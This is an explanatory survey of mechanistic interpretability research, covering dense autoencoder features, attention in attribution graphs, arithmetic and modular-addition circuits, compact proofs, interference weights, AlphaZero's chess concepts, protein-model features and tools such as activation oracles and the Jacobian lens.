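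Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An autoencoder feature's activation cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two features to represent. A researcher who labels the two separately is labeling halves of a single scale.

The team then compared the features with properties that a list of example passages would not make obvious, and found several groups:

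| What the feature tracks | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or text | Activity along the feature's direction varies with distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start |
| Words that carry meaning, as opposed to "the" or "in" | The word's grammatical class predicts activity fairly well |
| First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same letter |
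| Confidence | Removing it changes the entropy of the output, but much less if normalisation cannot respond |

The dense features in the last group resemble the entropy neurons because both write into directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. These features made up 40% of the dense features in one of the model's last layers. Some had hardly any effect on entropy, so the directions a feature writes into are not enough on their own to label it.

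Another group of features seems to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues amplified one feature of the pair, the model's text tended to move towards the topic that feature had marked earlier in the same passage. A language model judged which topic the new text was closer to. It could not decide in 4% of cases when given examples from the same passage, and in 71% when given examples from other passages.

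The pair may work as a slot for the current topic, with contents that depend on the text. This would explain why nobody could find a fixed topic for either feature. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that each feature has a constant meaning too abstract to recognise, so this label is less certain than the others.

### Steps that earlier graphs left out

A circuit can also be hard to name because the attribution graph leaves out the step that explains it. The first attribution graphs showed that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model copied it from that particular token, as in the multiple-choice question about World War II.

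Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing information. An attention score comes from multiplying a query vector and a key vector. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over all pairs of features:

attention score = sum of (activity of query feature × activity of key feature × strength of their interaction)

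The full formula has extra terms for constants and for activity that the features do not reproduce. The method also records how much each attention head contributed to each connection in the graph. Researchers can then look up the pairs of features that made a head attend to a given token.

In the World War II question, the heads were responding to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They have a general tendency to attend to such features, which becomes stronger when the prompt requires a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to A or C. The explanation is still incomplete because error nodes hide how the model combines the features for 1945 and for the end of the war, which both feed into the "correct answer" feature.

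The older graphs could also be misleading about how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about the color of a banana. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected it to recall the banana's color, then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both graphs, the features on "banana" strongly influenced the features that led to the answer, but these inputs did not explain why the answers differed.

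The important difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. When the team suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side, the second set took over and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads respond differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23", so they seem to check whether two things fit together. With the older method, a researcher could have labelled every node correctly without explaining the answer, because the relevant information was in the connections.

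The method has its own limits. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation also has to account for why the head did not attend to other tokens, which researchers still have to check by hand. Other heads can also compensate when some are changed. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt, the team had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads.

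Researchers outside Anthropic are working on the same gap. In February 2026, OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, announced what it calls complete replacement models through its software project *Llamascopium*. These combine transcoders with a sparse imitation of the attention layers, so attention has its own nodes, which researchers can inspect and label like other features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone create such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and includes a new version of the Dallas graph. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for examining what a single attention head does across many texts. This could help with heads like those in the banana example, whose role is hard to guess from one prompt.

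### The cases that nobody solved

Researchers mostly publish the circuits they understand, so these successes don't show that every unlabelled circuit has a simple description that the right method would uncover.

The choice of tasks adds to this problem. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that researchers can easily check and that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Line-breaking meets both conditions, since anyone can count characters and change the width of a text. It is much harder to write a series of prompts in which only the quality of medical advice, say, varies, and by known amounts.

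Some of the same studies also report what they could not explain. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they examined, and suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how strongly each seemed to form a single multi-dimensional feature. The days of the week came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They do not know why they found so few interpretable groups. There may not be many, the clustering may have missed them, or some of the high-scoring groups may represent something the researchers did not recognise.

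## Do some circuits have no short description?

Some circuits may lack a name because they have no short description. A circuit could consist of hundreds of separate rules, each easy to state, with no common principle. Researchers could then list its parts but not summarise it. Arithmetic is a good place to look for them, because anyone can work out the right answer and see how changing the circuit affects the model's answer.

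### Two paths to one sum

Lindsey and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the total, where a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit, where a "lookup table" feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

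This mechanism can be described in one sentence: estimate the total, look up the last digit, and choose the nearest number ending in that digit. It works whenever the estimate is off by less than five. The lookup table has 55 entries, one for each unordered pair of digits, but it also has a short description, because anyone who can add can fill in every entry.

The labels also work outside ordinary sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so volume 36 dates from 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels imply. They do not yet know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

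The model's own explanation does not help find a label. When the team asked how it had got 95, its response was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for the answer 95 showed the same estimate and lookup features as before.

### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less tidy mechanism in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each operation, about 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers) were enough for good performance.

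Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a certain remainder, when it has certain digits in certain places, or when the two numbers are equal.

An invented example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose four neurons each add one point to every number that fits their rule:

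- between 150 and 180
- even
- leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5
- leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3

Only 158 fits all four, so it gets the highest score, although no single neuron computes 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of mechanism a bag of heuristics.

The researchers matched neurons to rules automatically. For each neuron, they compared the prompts that a rule covers with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron had the most effect. If the two sets shared at least 60% of their prompts, the neuron counted as following the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule. They looked at the others by hand and saw no clear pattern.

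The 91% is probably an overestimate. The candidates included 83 remainder rules for each number, so every neuron had many chances to match one. For a broad rule such as "the first number is even", which covers half of all prompts, an unrelated neuron would overlap by about 50%. The threshold is much harder to reach by chance for narrow rules.

Two ablation experiments give better evidence. In one, the team removed all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other prompts. In the other, the team worked out which rules should apply to each prompt and, for that prompt, removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons that followed other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer this way reduced accuracy to almost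 zero at every training stage the team examined.

### Is "many overlapping rules" a name?

"Bag of heuristics" describes a type of mechanism. Someone who knows only this phrase would expect accuracy to fall gradually as neurons are removed, and the damage to depend on which numbers are in the prompt. To predict which sums the model will get wrong, they would also need the list of rules and the strength of each.

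The list alone may not be enough either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more rules applied to the wrong ones, though the researchers had expected fewer. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was somewhat lower on the wrong prompts, so the errors depend on how strongly each neuron acts and how reliably it follows its rule, which the labels don't specify.

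The circuit may still have a better summary. Rules about ranges resemble the rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and rules about digits resemble its lookup table, so the two studies may partly describe the same kind of mechanism in different detail. But the models differ, and Nikankin and colleagues found types of rule that do not fit neatly into two paths. They acknowledge that people chose the types of rule in advance, so their results would miss any principle nobody had thought of. Their models also read multi-digit numbers as single tokens, and a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

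### Addition on a clock

Small networks that do only one task are easier to check, because researchers can run them on every possible input. One popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used a modulus of 59, which gives only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add.

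They describe a solution that Nanda and colleagues had discovered in a small transformer. The network places each number on a circle. With a modulus of 12, the number a is at an angle A of 30 × a degrees, and the network stores the coordinates cos A and sin A. It can then add two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

To score a candidate answer c at angle C, the network compares its position with the position of the sum:

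score of c = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when C equals A + B, ignoring full turns. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees. The coordinates of 10 are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 3 are 0 and 1. The formulas give coordinates of 0.87 and 0.5 for the sum, which is the position of 1 on the circle. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.

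With a modulus of 59, the neighbours would score 0.994, so a little noise could change the answer. Networks reduce this risk by using several circles with different spacing. For the modulus of 12, suppose a second circle places each number 150 degrees after the previous one. On that circle, the neighbours of the right answer score −0.87. If the network averages the two circles, the right answer still scores 1, but the best wrong answer scores only 0.5.

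This "clock" algorithm is an example of a circuit with thousands of weights and a short, exact description.

### Pizza instead of a clock

The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do in its attention layers. Zhong and colleagues trained a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, so it could not easily multiply. It learned to add anyway, by taking the point halfway between the two numbers:

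midpoint = cos((A − B)/2) × [cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)]

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line. For 12 + 1, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, and for 8 + 5 it is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. Doubling these angles gives 30 and 390 degrees, which both point to 1. The candidate answers divide the circle into slices around such lines, so the researchers named this the "pizza" algorithm. After the doubling, the score is:

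score of c = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes some sums harder than others:

| Sum (modulus 12) | Clock score of 2 | Pizza score of 2 | Best wrong answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, and so are 9 and 3. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish their sums, even though 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close.

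Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the algorithm. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle fails on different pairs. They then trained many networks with varying amounts of attention. The pizza algorithm dominated when there was little attention, and the clock algorithm dominated above a threshold that was higher in wider networks. Networks can therefore learn the same task perfectly from the same data using circuits that need different names.

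Even in this simple setting, most networks could not be classified as a clock or a pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in clear circles. In some of the others, the numbers formed a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. The test for circles was strict, so some rejected networks may have used a slightly distorted clock or pizza. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study, so their results don't show whether these networks have short descriptions.

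### The layer that measures an area

The pizza account also didn't explain how the network doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP layer on every input and found that the angles came out doubled, but their description of the layer was in effect a table of inputs and outputs. A reader could easily have concluded that the 512 neurons did the doubling together and that no simpler description existed.

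Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a simpler description. Each neuron works mainly with one circle and has a phase, an angle φ that determines which midpoints activate it. The phase in its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to measure the area under a curve. Writing S for A + B, the area is:

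∫ ReLU[cos(S/2 + φ)] × cos(C + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(S − C)

The integral runs over a full turn, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. Substituting θ for S/2 + φ shows why the formula holds. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − (S − C)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels out because its values on either side of zero are equal and opposite. This leaves cos(S − C) times 2/3, the area under cos θ × cos 2θ between −90 and 90 degrees. The right-hand side is the clock score, in which the angle S/2 has been doubled to S.

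Five neurons are enough to show this working. In this invented example, the sum is 12 + 1, so S/2 is 15 degrees, and the table gives each neuron's contribution to the answer 1:

| Phase | Activity | Weight for answer 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 72° | 0.05 | −0.99 | −0.05 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.54 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The contributions add up to 0.56. Multiplying this sum by the width of each rectangle (a fifth of a turn, or 1.26 radians) gives 0.71, close to the exact area of 0.67. The same neurons give 0.62 to the answer 2 and 0.61 to 12, so the correct answer scores highest. Someone examining any one of these neurons would see only that it is active over half the circle and promotes an odd mixture of answers.

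In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over real neurons differed from the exact area by 3–5%. They then trained 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151, every neuron used the same circle for its input and output. For 82% of the circles in those 100 networks, the errors were below 10%. The description therefore fits many networks well, but about a third failed the initial check that each neuron's input and output circles match.

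The team also had to correct the pizza account, because the network's scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second circle with doubled angles, which adds a term proportional to −cos(A − B) × cos(A + B − C). This term is largest where the pizza score is weakest. If we give it a made-up weight of one half, the score for 1 + 1 falls from 1 to 0.5, while the score for 11 + 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the score for 10 + 4 rises from 0 to 0.5. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they played no significant role in the final predictions.

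In 2023 this layer had no known short description, but researchers had found one by the end of 2024. They could already list what each neuron did, and arranging the neurons by phase let them replace the list with a formula. The rules in a language model's bag could also turn out to have a short description. Modular addition is an unusually easy case, though, because the task has an exact circular structure. A circuit that draws on many irregular facts may have no such formula.

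Even "clock" and "pizza" may be two versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 1 to 12 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. In one pizza network with a modulus of 59, a neuron that is active on some number is also active on the numbers four above and four below it, so it roughly tracks a remainder on division by four. Groups of neurons with other spacings narrow down the answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network. This name covers more networks than the older ones, but researchers can't use it to predict that a pure pizza circuit will fail on opposite numbers, so the most useful name depends on which predictions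 they need.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Counting words is a poor way to test whether a description is short, since "bag of heuristics" is only three words. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter measure, under which an explanation should let someone prove how well a model performs without running it on every input. In the general procedure that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, a program uses the model's weights and the explanation to calculate a level of performance that the model is certain to reach. A good explanation yields a guarantee close to the true performance and needs little computation.

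Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is simple. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and it copies the number that gets the most attention. The team wrote proofs that use more or less of this explanation:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
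|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| More detail on how those paths work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. The models are still 99.9% accurate, so the gap comes from what the explanation leaves out.

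Much of that gap comes from small errors with no visible structure. The model's weights never match the explanation exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of the differences. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 12 unexplained parts of the model can each change this lead by one point in either direction. If their effects are independent, they will usually change the lead by three or four points in total, which doesn't change the answer. But without information about how these effects combine, a proof must allow for a change of 12 points, which would reverse the result. Gross and colleagues call these accumulating errors a key challenge, and the problem gets worse with more components.

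Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their fast proof could only guarantee that the MLP layer's error was below 48–70% of the exact result, when the real error was 3–5%. They knew the neurons acted as rectangles under a curve but had no quick way to show how the errors from unevenly spaced rectangles cancel.

By this standard, the list of rules for addition in Llama would be a good explanation if we could use it to guarantee the model's accuracy with much less work than running all 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300. A short proof would show that a short description exists, but failing to find one would not settle the question, because someone might still find one later.

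### Weights with no purpose

Some of the leftover structure may have no purpose. With the three colours that share two neurons, for example, blue lowers the red reading only because three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They trained two small networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random values. The weights that the task requires were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights could not separate them. The researchers stress that this work is very preliminary and that readers should have low confidence in its claims.

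*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) later found the same thing in a trained language model, though one with only a single layer. When completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A labeller who assumed that every large weight had a function would have to invent one for this weight.

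To see how common such weights are, the team rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They measured how much each weight changed the model's output and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% of the weights increased the loss, the prediction error that training minimises, by only 0.01 from about 3.3. Removing 85% increased it by 0.07.

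Nearly all the weights with the strongest effects were helpful, and the strongest had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. If larger models are similar, interference could explain many of the minor edges in an attribution graph, but it would be a less likely explanation for a group such as C16, whose removal stopped the unsafe medical advice.

Removing interference did not make the tiny model easy to describe. From a sample of 7,765 weights, the team estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit from helpful weights would take about 2.4% of all the weights, or some eight million, nearly three times the model's original parameter count. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Turner and colleagues suspect that the number is so high partly because they described the model in terms of individual tokens and features. Describing it with units such as languages or parts of speech might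 replace thousands of separate connections with one rule, such as that a token ending a word leads to one beginning a new word.

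## Can a circuit compute something people have no word for?

A circuit may have a short description that people cannot give because they lack a concept it depends on. Elhage and colleagues imagined such a case, in which AlphaFold relies on a chemical structure that no chemist recognises.

People may have no word for a concept yet. A chess player who has never heard of a "fork" can see that a knight is attacking two pieces at once, and can learn the word in a minute. The claim that no word is possible is much stronger. Anyone can attach a label to anything, and "C16" already names the cluster behind the unsafe medical advice. So the claim has to mean that no amount of teaching would let people use the label, which requires telling when the circuit is active and what would happen if someone changed it.

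If people could study some examples and then handle new ones, that would be good evidence that a word is merely missing. Evidence that no word is possible is harder to get. People would have to fail after long training on varied examples, and a second neural network would have to learn the same thing from those examples, to show that they contained enough information. Even then, people might succeed with a better teacher.

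### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) came close to running such a test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

The team started from positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, so that the concepts would come from late in its training. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that could account for the choice. At every step, it had to satisfy:

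v · (activations in the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations in the rejected line)

They also wanted v to involve as few neurons as possible. In a hypothetical network with three neurons, the activities at the first step might be 2, 5, 1 in the chosen line and 3, 1, 4 in the rejected one. At the second step, the activities might be 3, 6, 1 and 2, 2, 0, respectively. Only the second neuron is more active in the chosen line at both steps, so v would involve only that neuron. For plans that prevent something from happening, the team reversed the inequality.

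Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected positions that exemplified it and trained a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, to copy the final version's moves in those positions. They then tested the student on new positions that exemplified the concept and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

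To test for novelty, they recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. A concept passed if the main directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the candidates. A concept that passes may still have a name, because the test only measures how well activations on human games capture it.

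Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set. Nobody gave them a name for any concept. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

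| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, but only by five, three, two and one puzzles. Together they went from solving 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Some of the gain may come from getting used to how AlphaZero plays, because no comparison group of players studied its lines in random positions, although the team had used that comparison for the student networks. However, a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and the players often mentioned that move in their comments before choosing another.

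One player went from solving none of the four puzzles for a concept to solving two. In one of the early puzzles, the player wanted to develop a bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provokes a black pawn into advancing to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. In one important line, White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces only because the pawn has advanced.

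Schut and colleagues take several sentences to describe this concept. It covers plans that improve one's own pieces, restrict the opponent's and exploit weaknesses, and the team found that it was closely related to the known concepts of "space" and "recapture". These are ordinary chess terms, and provoking a pawn with a bishop is also a known trick. The team suggests that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies in a given position. For example, it gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. People may not have been in the habit of combining these familiar ideas in this way, and so never needed a word for it.

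The study is therefore modest evidence that people can learn a machine's concept from examples before it has a name. It is much less informative about whether some concepts are beyond people, because the team kept only the most teachable ones and taught them to some of the world's best players. The team describes one player who found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about playing for space while a pawn down, but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. A concept beyond human reach might produce a miss like this, since a network had learned the concept from similar examples. But a single miss could also be bad luck, and the team thinks the player may have needed more examples.

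### Features that match no entry in a database

Biologists have many labels that can be compared with a network's features. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used these labels to study ESM-2-8M, a small language model for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by predicting hidden ones. Simon and Zou trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on each of the model's six layers, then compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database that marks the parts of known proteins.

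In the best layer, 2,548 features (25%) matched an annotation, though the reported share across layers was under 20%. At most 46 of the 320 neurons in a layer matched one. The features matched 143 different annotations, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, none of the features matched a biological annotation, though hundreds still responded to one particular amino acid. Matching a biological annotation by chance therefore seems much harder than getting a high label score for a random language model.

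People may also have words for features among the other 75% or more. One of the unmatched features responds to a repeating structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and use each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, and the correlation hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Claude could also see the database's information on each protein, so the descriptions may only partly explain the correlation.

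A feature can also match a known category whose name describes it poorly. One feature is active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase region, which is several hundred amino acids long and belongs to an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. Simon and Zou count this as a perfect match because the feature is active in every such region in the test set and nowhere else. The label correctly predicts which proteins will activate the feature, but it doesn't explain why the feature is active at those two positions.

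The confirmed biological findings in *InterPLM* come from features that matched known labels, not from unmatched ones. One matched feature is active on a short pattern called a Nudix box. It was also active on a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix pattern for that protein, so the Swiss-Prot annotation was probably incomplete.

The closest case to a discovery is an unmatched feature for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In a protein with known binding sites, the feature is active right next to the sites that bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou used this pattern to propose binding sites in a related protein that had none on record, though they note that these still need to be validated. If the proposal is correct, biologists will have learned a new fact about that protein. But "binding site"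 is an old concept, so even this success would not show a network using an idea that biologists lacked.

All these results concern single features. Simon and Zou left it to later work to explain how the features combine into circuits, for example to predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

### The case for coining words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent new words for the concepts they find in models. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so an existing word will rarely fit a machine's concept exactly.

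They concede that any concept may be describable in ordinary language if the description is long enough, but argue that long descriptions are hard to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house" could not easily go on to talk about a houseboat or a courthouse. A useful word also has to be specific enough to convey something, but not so specific that it describes one exact state of the network and hardly ever applies.

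New words may also prevent the common mistake of assuming that a model's concept is the same as the human one. OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the neuron responds to whatever people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept and the human one only overlap.

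They also expect systems that outperform people to move away from human concepts, contrary to the view that models will come to share those concepts as they improve. They point out that nobody can explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes the response completely. They answer those who would prefer a full map of a model's circuits by noting that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand it. The comparison is not quite fair to circuit research, because researchers can read and change every activation in a model, while the worm's wiring diagram does not record its neural activity.

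Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model receives each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers learned embeddings for the new words from preference data, which shows which responses are better in some respect, and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word stands for a human idea of how long a response should be, and another for a human idea of variety. By using these words in prompts, the researchers could control the length of responses and get more varied ones. A third word stands for the model's own standard of a good response, and they used it in prompts to see what kinds of response met that standard.

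Only the third word is relevant to an unlabelled circuit, because the other two convey human concepts to the model rather than the model's concepts to people. Even with the third word, a person learns what it means by reading the responses it produces, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles. The word makes it easy to request more examples, but the reader still has to work out what they have in common.

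One objection is that a new word helps only if people can use it to predict something. Hewitt and colleagues partly agree. They write that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and that new words work best for ideas just beyond what the learner already knows.

Researchers could test this on C16 by showing several people the prompts on which the cluster contributes most and least, then asking them to predict its contribution on new prompts and the effect of removing it. If these people did well, and could also teach someone who had never seen the activations, "C16" would have become a real word. If they predicted the cluster's contribution well but not the effect of removing it, they would have learned which inputs activate it but not its readout. If they predicted neither well, poorly chosen examples might be the reason, so the researchers would have to try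 others before concluding that the concept is beyond people.

### Asking another model to describe the activity

Language models can write labels from example passages, but they can also work directly from activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the other model had been fine-tuned to play a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word, "tree", without using it. The oracle identified both the goal of the game and the word. Karvonen and colleagues found that even oracles with narrow training could handle quite different tasks, and that more varied training data consistently improved performance.

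It is hard to know where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Part of the standard training may encourage this, because it has the oracle predict the tokens before or after the activations it receives. If an oracle given C16's activity answered "a question about medication", the answer might correctly describe the prompt but have nothing to do with what C16 contributes. A fair comparison would put the same question to a model that sees only the text. The oracle's answer is informative about the activations to the extent that it is better than that model's.

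An oracle also learns to answer in existing words, so it would probably give an unnamed concept the nearest familiar name. Hewitt and colleagues want to avoid this mistake.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a design that separates prediction from naming. One network, the encoder, compresses a model's activations into a small number of active concepts. Another, the decoder, receives only those concepts and a question about the model's behavior, and predicts the model's response. The two are trained together, so the encoder learns concepts that help with prediction, whether or not anyone has a word for them. An automated pipeline attaches labels such as "explosives" or "violence" only afterwards.

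This would directly measure what a label leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder correctly predicts the model's behaviour 80% of the time from the concepts, while someone given only the concepts' labels is right 60% of the time and someone given neither is right 50% of the time. The labels would then account for a third of the improvement over 50%. The other two thirds would come from useful information that the labels did not convey, either because the pipeline chose poor words or because there were no good ones.

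### What a model can put into words

A model might also be able to describe its own activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, measures how much of a model's activity is in a form that it could put into words. The work is mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the team calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's final activations, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J. For an activation h, the score of every word in the vocabulary is then:

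scores = W × normalised(J × h)

Here W is the matrix that normally turns final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce at some point, on average across contexts. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

The lens can reveal intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. It shows "spider" for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When the team swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar prompts.

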